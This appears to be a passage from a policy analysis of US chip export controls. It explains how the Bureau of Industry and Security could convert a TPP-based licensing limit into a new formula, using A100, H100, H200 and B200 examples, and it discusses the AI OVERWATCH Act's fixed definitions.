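The methods described so far change the number and keep the formula. Changing the formula is a separate decision, and it can be easy to miss when the number stays the same. When BIS switched to TPP in 2023, for example, it kept the number 4,800 but also dropped the condition on interconnect bandwidth, so the A800 and H800 then needed licences.

The simplest way to convert an old limit is to score one reference chip under both formulas:

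new limit = old limit × (reference chip's new score ÷ its old score)

If BIS replaced TPP with a plain count of operations per second in a chip's fastest format, the new limit would depend on which chip was used to convert the old one. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and performs 1,248 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so using it as the reference turns a TPP limit of 4,800 into 1,200 trillion operations per second. Using the H100 gives 600 trillion, because it has no 4-bit arithmetic and its fastest format is 8-bit. The 1,200 trillion limit would let a chip with the H100's formats reach a TPP of 9,600 before it needed a licence, while the 600 trillion limit would require a licence for a chip with the A100's formats at a TPP of 2,400.

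Even a modest correction to TPP can change which chips are allowed. Suppose BIS raised the weight of FP4 from 4 to 7.2, to match the 90% estimate of its value in training. The H200's score would stay the same, but the score of half a B200 would rise from 18,000 to 32,400, above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. BIS could raise the limit above 32,400 to keep that chip eligible, but that would also admit chips without FP4 that are twice as fast as an H200 at FP8.

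No single number can reproduce the old limit for every chip, because a new metric ranks them differently. BIS should score every product near the limit under both formulas, publish a list of those whose control status would change, and decide which changes it wants. It could also apply both limits for six months, requiring a licence for chips above either one. This would prevent companies from exporting large numbers of chips that are no longer controlled under the new limit before officials find errors in the conversion. BIS should make the rule stricter or looser only in a separate step, so that companies and Congress can distinguish the effect of changing the formula from the effect of changing the number.

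The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the TPP formula harder to revise. It defines TPP and performance density by BIS's technical notes as they stood on 1 January 2026. If BIS later gave FP4 a different weight, exporters would have to calculate two scores with the same name, one for the regulations and one for the statute. Congress could avoid this by letting BIS update the formula if it publishes the conversion and the list of affected chips.
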